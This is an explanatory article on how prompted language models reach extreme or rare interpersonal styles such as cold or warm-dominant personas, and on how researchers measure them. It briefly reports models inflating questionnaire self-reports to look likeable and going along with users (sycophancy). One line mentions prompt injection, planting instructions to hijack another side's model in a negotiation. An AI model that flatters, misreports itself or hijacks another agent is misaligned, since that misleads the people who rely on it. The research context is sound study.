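# Extreme and unusual interpersonal styles in prompted language models

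## What is an interpersonal style, and what is claimed for language models?

An interpersonal style is a characteristic way of treating other people, such as how readily someone takes charge or defers, and how warm or distant they are. Psychologists have measured these differences since the 1950s, mostly with questionnaires and observers' ratings. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show them too, because a few sentences of instruction will change how a model writes. A hospital can have a model play an angry patient for staff to practise with, and a researcher can have two models haggle, one cold and the other eager to please.

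### The interpersonal circumplex

The usual map of these styles goes back to the psychologist Timothy Leary. His research group recorded people in discussion and therapy groups, and judges described what each person did to the others with verbs such as insult, challenge, answer and help. The researchers reduced several hundred terms to sixteen themes and found that each was a mixture of power and affiliation. In Leary's 1957 version, the vertical axis runs between dominance and submission, the horizontal axis runs between hostility and affection, and the sixteen themes form a circle around them.

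Jerry Wiggins gave the circle a stronger statistical basis with the Interpersonal Adjective Scales of 1979, which he and two colleagues revised in 1988. Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997) tested how closely both versions reproduce an ideal circle. Psychologists now call the circle the interpersonal circumplex and usually divide it into eight 45-degree octants. Many call dominance "agency" and warmth "communion".

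Some of Wiggins's adjectives are difficult ("ironhearted", "unsparkling"), so Markey and Markey (2009), in *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex*, wrote a shorter questionnaire using everyday phrases. The table gives one of their phrases for each octant and, in the last column, an invented reply to a colleague who asks to move a meeting from Thursday to Friday.

| Octant | Angle | Questionnaire phrase | A reply in that style |
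|---|---|---|---|
| Warm–agreeable | 0° | Reassure others | "Of course. Is everything all right at home?" |
| Gregarious–extraverted | 45° | Start conversations | "Friday's great! I'll book us all a table for lunch first." |
| Assured–dominant | 90° | Do most of the talking | "No. Thursday at ten, as planned." |
| Arrogant–calculating | 135° | Cut others to pieces | "Learn to keep a calendar. Thursday, and come prepared this time." |
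| Cold-hearted | 180° | Don't fall for sob stories | "Your childcare isn't my problem." |
| Aloof–introverted | 225° | Have little to say | "Fine." |
| Unassured–submissive | 270° | Speak softly | "Oh, um, whichever you think is best." |
| Unassuming–ingenuous | 315° | Tolerate a lot from others | "No trouble at all, I'll shift my own things." |

If the octants are ordered in a circle, neighbouring octants should correlate positively, octants at right angles hardly at all, and opposite octants negatively. This gives 288 predictions that one correlation will be larger than another. Markey and Markey tested them in two samples of about 250 adults each, and 287 held in one sample and 286 in the other.

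A person's eight octant scores reduce to a single point on the map. Write zᵢ for the standardised score on octant i and θᵢ for its angle:

dominance = 0.3 × Σ zᵢ sin θᵢ

warmth = 0.3 × Σ zᵢ cos θᵢ

The point's angle, arctan(dominance / warmth) adjusted for the quadrant, identifies the style. Its distance from the centre, √(warmth² + dominance²), measures how extreme the style is.

Because the scores are standardised, the centre of the circle represents the average person in the sample, who is fairly warm rather than neutral. The 501 adults in Markey and Markey's first study averaged 3.92 out of 5 on the warm items, 2.24 on the cold-hearted ones and 2.21 on the dominant ones. Someone who gives the cold-hearted phrases a middling 3 is therefore about one standard deviation colder than average. Likewise, a model's style can be called "extreme" only relative to the average of a specified population.

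### Extreme styles and unusual combinations

An extreme style is a point far from the centre of the circle. Leary gave each segment a moderate name and an exaggerated one, so "managerial" and "autocratic" share a direction but differ in intensity. Clinical questionnaires still work this way. In *Are Online Social Experiences Associated With General Interpersonal Problems?*, Smith, Marquez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,356 American adults with items that describe an exaggerated form of each style, such as "I try to control other people too much" for the dominant pole.

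An unusual combination is a set of traits that seldom occur together, whether or not any one of them is extreme. The main example is a person who is both very warm and very dominant, such as a manager who refuses every request for a raise but leaves each employee feeling looked after. *Distant and Distressed*, a study of interpersonal problems in anxiety and depression, labels the whole quadrant from 0 to 90 degrees warm-dominant. Mild versions of this combination are fairly common, since the gregarious octant is in the middle of that quadrant.

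The strong version seems to be rare because it requires a person to score high on two nearly unrelated traits. In Markey and Markey's two samples, the dominant and warm octant scales correlated at 0.01 and −0.09, so a person's dominance barely predicts their warmth. If two traits are independent, one person in a hundred falls in the top tenth on both. These correlations don't suggest that being high on one trait makes a person low on the other. Negotiation scholars think people find it hard to empathise and assert at the same moment, but that claim is about effort in a live encounter, and a questionnaire correlation can't settle it.

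On a circle of radius 1, a style at 45 degrees scores only about 0.71 on each axis. A style that scored 1 on both warmth and dominance would lie outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. A "very warm and very dominant" style is therefore usually extreme as well as an unusual combination, and a model that fails to produce it may be failing because of the extremity or the combination.

Some unusual combinations of traits don't show up on the circle. In the first sample, the dominant and submissive octants correlated at −0.64, so it is unusual for a person to do most of the talking and also dislike being the centre of attention. But the two scores cancel out, so that person is placed near the middle of the circle, alongside people with no marked style.

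### The Big Five

Most research on personality in language models uses another scheme, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The structure of interpersonal traits*, McCrae and Costa (1989) analysed questionnaires from 315 adults and ratings by their peers and spouses, and concluded that two of these traits, extraversion and agreeableness, define the interpersonal circumplex. They also found that response biases do not explain the circular order of interpersonal traits.

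The two schemes are rotated against each other. Markey and Markey located extraversion at 43 degrees, halfway between warm and dominant, and agreeableness at 317 degrees, halfway between warm and submissive. (Their printed formula for the angle has its ratio upside down, but the angles they report are the right ones.) With the rotation rounded to 45 degrees, the conversion is:

extraversion ≈ (warmth + dominance) / √2

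agreeableness ≈ (warmth − dominance) / √2

This affects how to read the evidence on models, because telling a model to be "extremely agreeable" means asking for both warmth and deference, while "extremely disagreeable" means arrogant more than cold. The very warm, very dominant negotiator would be described as extremely extraverted and only average in agreeableness, which doesn't sound unusual.

The size of the rotation is also unsettled. *PsychAdapter* (2024), which modifies a model's architecture so that it generates text for chosen trait scores, uses 22.5 degrees. Its published equations appear to have the two trait names swapped, because as printed they give a purely dominant persona a high score for agreeableness. Exchanging the names gives the expected signs, but it puts extraversion closer to dominance and agreeableness closer to warmth than in Markey and Markey's data. Results from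 Big Five prompts therefore apply only roughly to interpersonal style.

### Persona prompts and the default persona

A persona prompt is text that assigns a model a character or style, usually before the conversation starts. It stays in the context the model uses to generate every later reply. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) provides a full set for the circumplex, with five prompts for dominance and five for warmth. Each is a short paragraph describing behaviour, with sample lines. The most dominant prompt includes "You actively control the conversation, make demands, and interrupt", and the least dominant includes hesitant lines such as "I'm not sure exactly... what do you think?" The coldest prompt includes the line "Is that all now?" A separate role description makes the model a hospital patient whose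 appointment the clinic has postponed several times.

Any of the five dominance prompts can be combined with any of the five warmth prompts, which gives 25 combinations. These form a square that includes the difficult corners, where both dominance and warmth are at an extreme. Pielage and colleagues treat the two axes as independent, which they are in theory, but whether a model keeps them separate in its writing has to be tested.

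Without a persona prompt, a model behaves like a helpful assistant, which is its default persona. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this persona arises because a model first learns to predict every kind of text, which lets it play many characters, and its developers then train it to play one of them, an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless.

Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, to see where the default assistant persona sits among them. Each role got five persona prompts and 240 questions, for a total of 1,200 replies. They recorded the models' internal activity during the replies and extracted the directions along which the roles differed most. The main direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The default persona lay within 3% of the full range from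 the consultant end, but well away from either end on the next nine directions. In one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, the traits closest to the default included "diplomatic", "patient" and "supportive", while "petty" and "sarcastic" were among the furthest. The main direction is neither warmth nor dominance, but these traits suggest that a model asked to play someone unpleasant probably starts far from that role.

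Questionnaires place the default persona more directly on the two axes. *SAC* (2025), a framework for measuring and adjusting traits in models, reports that every unprompted model scored at least 4.5 out of 5 on warmth, while assertiveness fell in a middle band between 2 and 4.5. *SAC* compares these scores with a typical human average of about 3. Markey and Markey's adults averaged 3.92 on their warm items, so the gap between models and people may be much smaller than this comparison suggests, though the two questionnaires differ. The models' scores are also self-reports. Pielage and colleagues observe something similar in conversation, where models tend to stay friendly however the user behaves.

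### The claim for AI agents

In 2026 Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan, negotiation researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argued that prompted models could make it possible to do negotiation research that can't be done with human subjects. The classic advice to negotiators is to balance opposites, such as by both empathising and asserting, or by being soft on the people and hard on the problem. People do this badly, so nobody has been able to test the advice under controlled conditions. Vaccaro and Curhan propose "personality engineering", which means setting an AI agent's persona at chosen values on an established personality framework. They recommend the circumplex, whose coordinates are warmth and dominance.

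They credit AI agents with four properties that human negotiators lack: precision, repertoire, consistency and scalability. An experimenter can specify an agent's style exactly. The agent can adopt any combination of warmth and dominance, including combinations that are rare in people. It keeps its style under pressure better than a person does, and it can do so in as many negotiations as the experimenter can pay for.

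Scalability is the easiest claim to accept, since Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had already run more than 180,000 negotiations between prompted agents in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Consistency would be valuable if it holds, because people tend to adjust their style to each other's. According to *Seamless Interaction* (2025), which describes a large set of recorded conversations, circumplex theory predicts that encounters go more smoothly when partners match on warmth and differ on dominance. A human negotiator told to stay cold therefore has to resist the pull to match a friendly counterpart's warmth.

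An experimenter can control the wording of a prompt exactly, but may have less precise control over the style it produces. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the role and manner of expression while keeping the personality specification fixed, and the traits conveyed by the dialogue changed. The paper compares this to how people show different sides of themselves at work and at home, but cautions that such impressions do not amount to personality in the psychological sense.

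Vaccaro and Curhan are cautious about inferring human behaviour from AI agents. In notes on the studies they cite, they point out that similar outcomes can come from different processes. In one set of bargaining games, groups of people and groups of models produced about the same total surplus, but the models made conservative offers that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and were refused more often. Vaccaro and Curhan also note that AI agents reach deals more often than people do, and that some of their tactics are specific to machines, such as prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message to hijack the other side's model. They say it is difficult to draw valid inferences from AI-generated substitutes for human participants, and they describe a research design that treats model output as potentially informative but not interchangeable with human data.

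Their case rests on three questions of fact, and the answers need not agree.

- **Can the style be reached?** This is a matter of fidelity, of how closely the behaviour matches the assigned point in both angle and distance. A model told to be ruthless may come out merely brisk.
- **Does the result resemble people?** A persona can score as highly dominant and still dominate in a way that no human being does. Trained actors can also play an assigned style, so ordinary negotiators are not the only comparison.
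- **Does it last?** Much of the evidence on duration comes from fictional characters and simulated students, who have facts and gaps in knowledge to keep straight as well as a manner. For style alone the test is simpler. A model that opens a negotiation icily and is apologising by the tenth message did reach its style, and then lost it.

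## How can one tell which style a model is showing?

Researchers have four ways to identify a model's style. They can have the model answer a personality questionnaire in persona, ask people or other models to rate its writing, count features of its language such as hedges and thank-yous, or give it a task and record its choices. The results often disagree, so a claim that a model "can be cold" means little unless the reader knows how coldness was measured.

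### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are popular and take little effort to run. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova (2026) gave six small models one-line prompts that assigned a high or low level of one trait, and had them answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times per prompt. The models' average scores mostly matched the assigned levels. Gemma 2, when told it had low agreeableness, scored 1.33 on that trait, where the lowest possible score is 1. But it didn't agree with the item "Insult people" in any of those 100 runs. This doesn't show in the trait score, which averages ten items.

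A questionnaire mainly tests whether a model can work out how its persona would answer. If the prompt contains "you are cold" and the item is "I don't fall for sob stories", the model needs only reading comprehension to agree. The same model may still reply kindly when a user tells it a sob story.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can often recognise from an item's wording which trait it measures. When they rewrote the items to make this less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. They also compared eight open-weight models' questionnaire results with the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to 104 real queries, using replies whose traits human raters had helped establish. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits in similar order, with an average correlation of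 0.77, but their correlations with the reply probabilities were only 0.26 and 0.11. These averages are rough, because each ranking covers only five traits and the figures for single models ran from −0.80 to 0.90. Still, people's questionnaire answers did predict which of these replies they identified with.

### Social desirability bias

People tend to answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and models do the same. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024, later published in PNAS Nexus) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a fresh conversation for each batch. GPT-4's agreeableness score was 3.64 out of 5 when it got one question at a time and 4.41 when it got twenty. Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness also rose, and neuroticism fell. The average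 shift was 1.2 human standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 88th percentile.

This seems to happen because a longer batch makes it obvious that the questions belong to a personality test. After five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as giving it five questions at once. Rewording every item so that agreement counted against the trait cut the bias roughly in half. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) that models learn the behaviour from their training data and from training on human feedback.

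Social desirability bias raised GPT-4's questionnaire scores by 0.89 standard deviations on extraversion and 1.20 on agreeableness. With the usual 45-degree rotation from the Big Five to the circumplex, this makes the model look about 1.5 standard deviations warmer and 0.2 less dominant. When a model is given a cold persona, matching its answers to the prompt makes it look colder on a questionnaire than it behaves, while social desirability bias makes it look warmer. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

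Questionnaires are less prone to flattering answers when they make a model choose between equally desirable statements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave 50 personas to nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families and told them to answer either honestly or so as to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly shifted all five traits in all nine models, for a total of 45 shifts. Only 4 of these remained significant when the models instead chose which of two equally desirable statements about different traits better described the persona. The scores matched the assigned personality somewhat less well in the paired format, though it also collected half as many answers. The format only removes the incentive to look good, so a model with a cold persona can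 still pick the cold statement and then behave warmly.

### Choices in a task

The obvious way to check is to observe what the model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agreeable persona using three styles of prompt. Each model filled in a questionnaire and took a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. In the test, the model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw the same dilemma introduced by a user who held the opposite view. The researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

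They then tested how well each result predicted whether a model had received the agreeable persona or a default prompt. Self-reported agreeableness predicted it very well, with logistic regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4. At 3.6, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of an agreeable persona by about 37. For sycophancy the coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.32, and even the largest multiplies the odds by only 1.4. Similarly, a second persona, high in self-control, changed the questionnaire scores but hardly changed the number of cards the model turned over in a gambling game.

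This is good evidence that a questionnaire score can't replace a test of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agreeable persona had no effect on how the models treated people, because the dilemma test measures only the deference in agreeableness, not the warmth. If a persona became much warmer but no more submissive, it would keep its opinion and appear to have failed the test.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *ActTraitBench* more carefully, by having people do each task and a questionnaire and keeping only the 11 tasks in which choices correlated with the matching trait. A typical task asks for a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then for a short explanation. The researchers told 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to be high or low on one trait at a time, where high meant 4 on a five-point scale and low meant 2.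 For 12 of the 14 models, the decisions were further from the target than the questionnaire answers were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 in its decisions.

So the gap persists in newer models, but it looks smaller than in *The Personality Illusion*. A model that ignored its prompt and always scored a neutral 3 would miss the targets of 2 and 4 by a full point, and most of these models came closer. Those targets are fairly moderate, so the study provides little evidence about extreme styles.

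Tasks have their own weaknesses. Even among the tasks that Yang and colleagues kept, people's choices correlated with their questionnaire scores at only 0.28 for compassion and 0.36 for assertiveness, so the two measures share about 8% and 13% of their variation. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) also cites earlier research in which a task's narrative framing explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the assigned persona did. Choices also leave out manner, which makes up most of interpersonal style. For example, two negotiators can settle on the same price even if one insulted the buyer and the other asked about the buyer's children.

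### Counting features of the language

A model's style shows at least partly in its words, which a program can count. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) defined eight customer personas, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, by how often each should use eight features of language. These features included questions, hedges, politeness markers, filler words and capital letters, and the target rate for each was none, low, medium or high. Models played these customers in 4,103 conversations with customer-service agents, and the researchers scored the results with two fixed formulas.

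- **Adherence** measures whether the personas come out in the right order. Take every pair of personas with different targets for a feature, count the pairs whose actual rates are in the right order, subtract those in the wrong order, and divide by the number of pairs. The result, Kendall's tau (the researchers use a version that adjusts for ties), is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a complete reversal.
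- **Distinguishability** measures whether the personas sound different from each other. A program reduces each conversation to the frequencies of its two- to four-character sequences, and calculates how often two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. Chance is 0.5.

When the prompt stated the target rates, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.63 for adherence and 0.67 for distinguishability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.02 and 0.41, so its customers all sounded much the same. The formulas always give the same text the same score, and unlike a judge's overall verdict, they show which feature went wrong.

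Linguistic markers can't show whether the result sounds like a person. Some models reached their politeness target by repeating "Thank you so much!", and Konnelly and colleagues warn that a persona can be faithful to its specification without being natural. Personas with few markers of any kind, such as the busy multitasker, stayed at chance level in every model. This is a serious limitation for cold and aloof styles, which consist largely of leaving things out. The meaning of some features also depends on context. For example, "Thank you for your input" contains a politeness marker but can be icy.

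A word list needs checking against human ratings before anyone relies on it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) counted phrases that signal refusal to measure how guarded models are. The count should have risen with people's ratings of guardedness, but it correlated with them at −0.42, so Contreras dropped it.

### Observer ratings

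A rater who reads the transcript is closest to the position of the persona's counterpart, and can take in wording, context and omissions together. But raters disagree. Pielage and colleagues had three experts with a background in psychology rate 109 German messages from patients and doctors for dominance and warmth. The usual measure of how well such raters agree is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In a common version it is:

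ICC = variance between messages / (variance between messages + variance between raters + remaining error)

An ICC of 1 means all differences in the scores come from the messages. In this version, a rater who always scores two points higher than the others lowers the ICC, even if all the raters rank the messages in the same order. The three experts reached 0.60 for dominance and 0.58 for warmth, so roughly 40% of the variation came from the raters or from noise. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) follows guidelines under which 0.60 to 0.74 is good and 0.75 or more is excellent. In that study, agreement was 0.60 for emotional reactions in single utterances and 0.81 for rapport over longer segments, which suggests warmth is easier to judge from a passage than from one message.

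Averaging the scores of several raters also makes them more reliable. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.58 and three raters, the reliability is 0.81.

Human raters are slow, so most studies use another language model as the judge. To validate a judge, researchers have people score a sample of the same replies with the same instructions, ideally without knowing the assigned style, and compare the two sets of scores. Some judges agree closely with people. In Yang and colleagues' study, the judge exactly matched the median of four human annotators on 64% of 200 responses and came within one level on 98.5%. *PERSONA* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.91 between two judges and three experts. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) checked its judge less thoroughly, with one of the researchers as the only annotator. For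 Big Five ratings, the judge matched 62% of that person's scores and came within one point on 88%. The 88% is limited evidence of agreement, because on a five-point scale a judge that always answered 3 would come within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

Pielage and colleagues got much worse results on the two dimensions that matter here. With a short prompt, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' dominance rating on under 2% of messages and was off by an average of 3.8 points on an eleven-point scale. Random guessing would match about 9%, so the model was probably wrong systematically. Llama 3.3 70B matched 30% and was off by an average of 1.1 points. Both are older models, and they were rating short German messages, many of which showed no clear style. ICCs and correlations also tend to be higher when the sample includes extreme cases, because the cases differ more from one another, so a judge that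 does well on extreme personas may still do badly on ordinary replies.

Researchers often report that several model judges agree with each other. Agreement suggests that the ratings contain little noise, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because models trained on similar text and feedback can share a mistake. If three judges all mistake short replies for cold ones, they will agree that a merely terse persona is cold. *Stable Personas*, a study of simulated people with ADHD, makes this point about its own judges, which agreed at an ICC of 0.90, so it also checks them against human experts.

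Contreras found signs of such a shared error. The study had 25 models, without personas, describe their own typical behaviour on a questionnaire written for language models. Then 151 people and three model judges rated samples of the models' writing. Averaged over five traits, people's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.09 with the models' self-reports. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts and engages, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had only the questionnaire and the judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked for this trait. The difference was barely significant in a sample of 25 models, so it suggests a shared error but does not establish one. The judges' ratings of verbosity also followed word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 against 0.44).

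*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a good judge can base its rating only on the conversation it is given. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) compares agents in small talk, negotiation, survival planning and empathetic dialogue. A persona rated "cold" in a negotiation may not be cold when it comforts someone.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants a persona that is friendly and firmly in charge, and sets the target at warmth 0.6 and dominance 0.8 on scales from −1 to 1. Observers who read the transcripts give average ratings of 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for dominance.

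| | Warmth | Dominance | Angle | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.6 | 0.8 | 53° | 1.00 |
| Observed | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23° | 0.76 |
| Difference | +0.1 | −0.5 | 30° towards warm | 24% less |

The model's style is about 30 degrees away from the one the researcher requested and a quarter less intense. This means the model was as friendly as requested but mostly failed to take charge.

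A single "in character" score would hide this. The cosine of the angle between the target and the result, which measures how similar their directions are, is 0.87 out of 1. An octant score would count the persona as a success, because both points are in the gregarious octant, which runs from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees. The straight-line distance between the two points is 0.51, which does show an error, but a persona with the right mixture at half the intensity (warmth 0.29, dominance 0.39) would also be 0.51 from the target. That persona needs a stronger prompt overall, whereas the one in the table needs more dominance and no more warmth.

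Averages can also hide inconsistency. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores units smaller than a whole reply and separately measures how consistent the persona is within the reply. The same idea applies to a series of messages. A persona that is at full intensity in every message, but swings about 40 degrees to either side of its average direction, also has an average distance of about 0.76. It would look mild and steady in the table, even though it might bark an order in one message and gush in the next.

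## How is a style written into a prompt, and how far does it move the model?

Most persona prompts use one of six formats, or a mixture of them. The table gives an invented sample of each, all in the style of a cold and domineering seller.

| Format | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| List of high and low traits | "You have high dominance and low warmth." |
| Graded adjectives | "You are extremely assertive, very bold, very cold and a bit harsh." |
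| Numeric targets | "Warmth: 10 out of 100. Dominance: 90 out of 100." |
| Behavioural description | "You set the terms, interrupt people and ignore personal appeals." |
| Example dialogue | "If the buyer asks for more time, answer: 'You have until five.'" |
| Character biography | "You are Helen Marsh, 58. You have run the family scrapyard since you were nineteen, and two partners have cheated you." |

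Each format leaves the model to infer something different. A trait list names the style, but the model has to infer how such a person talks. Example dialogue shows this, though not how the same person would handle other topics. A biography may give only events, and the events in Helen Marsh's could have made her ruthless or merely careful.

### Lists of high and low traits

*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), the usual starting point for this research, introduced the Machine Personality Inventory, a multiple-choice personality questionnaire for language models. It also introduced P2 prompting, in which a model expands the name of a trait into a short portrait of someone who has it.

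Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaLLM*, used a plain list instead. Their prompt began "You are a character who is" and continued with one term from each of five pairs, such as extroverted or introverted, and agreeable or antagonistic. They made ten copies of each of the 32 combinations, for 320 personas each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had every persona fill in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They reported the effect of the prompt as Cohen's d, which in its usual form is:

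d = (mean of the high group − mean of the low group) / standard deviation within the groups

Psychologists usually call a Cohen's d of 0.8 large. GPT-4's d was 5.47 for extraversion and 4.22 for agreeableness, so the high and low groups hardly overlapped.

The personas then wrote personal stories of about 800 words and were told not to mention their traits. GPT-3.5 mentioned them anyway in 97% of its stories and GPT-4 in 32%. Five people read 32 of the GPT-4 stories that didn't name any traits and guessed the writer's personality. Individual readers were right about extraversion 68% of the time but about agreeableness only 51%. A majority vote did better, at 84% and 69%. So although the prompt moved the agreeableness score by four standard deviations, a single reader judged agreeableness at close to chance. This is a small sample from an old model, and a story about oneself gives a persona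 little chance to be agreeable or nasty to anybody. The result is still a good reason to distrust large effect sizes from questionnaires.

Some readers, chosen at random, knew that an AI had written the stories. Ratings of extraversion correlated with the personas' questionnaire scores at 0.64 among readers who didn't know this, but at only 0.42 among those who did. For agreeableness, the correlations were nearly the same (0.33 and 0.32). The informed readers also found the stories less personal. Both groups read the same stories, so the difference must come from the readers. A fair comparison between models and human actors therefore needs raters who don't know which is which.

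Later models still vary a lot in how they respond to a short list. In Kao and Volkova's study, GPT-4o Mini scored 1.21 out of 5 on a questionnaire when prompted with "You have Low Agreeableness", while Claude 3 Haiku scored 3.39, above the middle of the scale. High agreeableness was easier to produce, with all six models scoring at least 4.42. The six were small models from 2024 and early 2025. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fairly close to its targets in the study by Yang and colleagues, though those targets were moderate.

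### Graded adjectives

A list of this kind has no setting between high and low. The best-known solution comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in December 2025 under the title *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They started from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of 70 adjectives for the Big Five, which come in opposite pairs such as silent and talkative, and extended it to 104. Then they added the qualifiers "a bit", "very" and "extremely", which gives nine levels:

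1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

A prompt applies the same level to every adjective for the trait. At level 7 for extraversion, the persona's description reads "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Each prompt also contains one of 50 short self-descriptions, with details such as enjoying remodelling homes, so that the personas vary.

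Serapio-García and colleagues tested twelve models with personas that varied one trait at a time. They combined each of five traits, at nine levels, with 50 self-descriptions, which made 2,250 personas per model. Each persona answered a 300-item questionnaire, with every item in a separate prompt so that an answer couldn't depend on earlier ones. The table gives the median scores at levels 1 and 9 for five of the models.

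| Model | Extraversion, level 1 to 9 | Agreeableness, level 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.02 to 4.90 | 1.07 to 4.66 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.07 to 4.98 | 1.23 to 4.69 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.16 to 4.40 | 2.23 to 4.47 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 1.67 to 4.12 | 2.37 to 4.12 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.32 to 3.10 | 2.33 to 3.27 |

The large models' scores covered nearly the whole scale, while Mistral 7B's moved by less than a point. Control was weaker when the prompt set all five traits to an extreme at once, with Flan-PaLM 540B's average range shrinking from 3.67 points to 2.53. This matters for interpersonal style because a point on the circumplex always involves two traits.

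The researchers also had the largest model of each family write social media posts in persona, and a program trained on people's status updates rated the personality in the posts. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the rating was 0.83 for extraversion and 0.89 for agreeableness. This is much better evidence than the questionnaire scores, since the models had to produce the style in their own words. But the posts may partly have repeated the adjectives in the prompt, as the stories in *PersonaLLM* did. Nobody in the experiment replied to the posts, either, and a persona that sounds disagreeable in a post can still be polite when someone asks it for help.

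Questionnaire scores and ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The prompts spread the personas evenly from one extreme to the other, and a wider spread raises a correlation, so I would not conclude that models are more consistent than people.

Adjectives are practical for specifying an interpersonal style because a researcher can choose them individually. The extraversion list above is mostly about dominance and energy. The agreeableness list includes words for warmth, such as "kind" and "sympathetic", but also "humble" and "cooperative", which suggest deference. A researcher who wants a warm and dominant persona can therefore combine "kind" and "sympathetic" with "bold" and "assertive", and leave out the rest.

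Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, used the same format in conversations between agents. Their disagreeable agents got a level 2 prompt that starts "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". In teams writing software together, disagreements rose from 2% to 51% of what Claude Sonnet 4's agents said, and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o and 51% for Grok-3. For DeepSeek V3.1, they rose only from 3% to 10%. Prompts for conscientiousness and openness didn't have this effect, so having a persona doesn't by itself explain the rise.

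A disagreeable persona changed agents' choices as well as their talk. In a bargaining game, pairs of GPT-4o agents without a persona reached a deal 37% of the time, while disagreeable pairs did so 1% of the time. The disagreeable agents still made counteroffers at close to the usual rate, but they almost never accepted one. This effect on behaviour is larger than the sycophancy test in *The Personality Illusion* would suggest, perhaps because bargaining offers more opportunities to act disagreeably.

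But part of the effect comes from the choice of words. "Unkind" and "selfish" are insults as well as descriptions. When Keluskar and colleagues paraphrased the prompt in neutral language, the effect was smaller, and how much remained depended on the model.

### Numeric targets

A number is more precise than "very" only if the prompt also states the scale. Without one, the model could interpret "warmth 80 out of 100" as either a position on a questionnaire's range or a percentile. On the questionnaire's range, 80 is close to ordinary, because the average for the adults in Markey and Markey's sample converts to 73 out of 100. As a percentile, it describes someone warmer than four people in five.

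*SAC* uses a prompt that defines a trait, sets it to a level from 1 to 5 and lists adjectives that describe each level. For warmth, level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". Level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", so the scale has no level for an icy persona.

Researchers set GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to levels 1, 3 and 5 on each of 16 traits, and asked each model 11,520 questions. Scores on the target trait were well below the default at level 1, near it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. They conclude that the method gives smooth control of intensity, but the test is too easy to support this, because a model can get a perfect result by copying the number in its prompt. For example, the prompt sets warmth to a number from 1 to 5, and the model then answers questions such as "How often do you cheer people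 up?" with a number from 1 to 5.

Even without a persona, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's warmth score depended on the questions. It was 4.90 on an ordinary questionnaire and 3.20 on *SAC*'s own questions.

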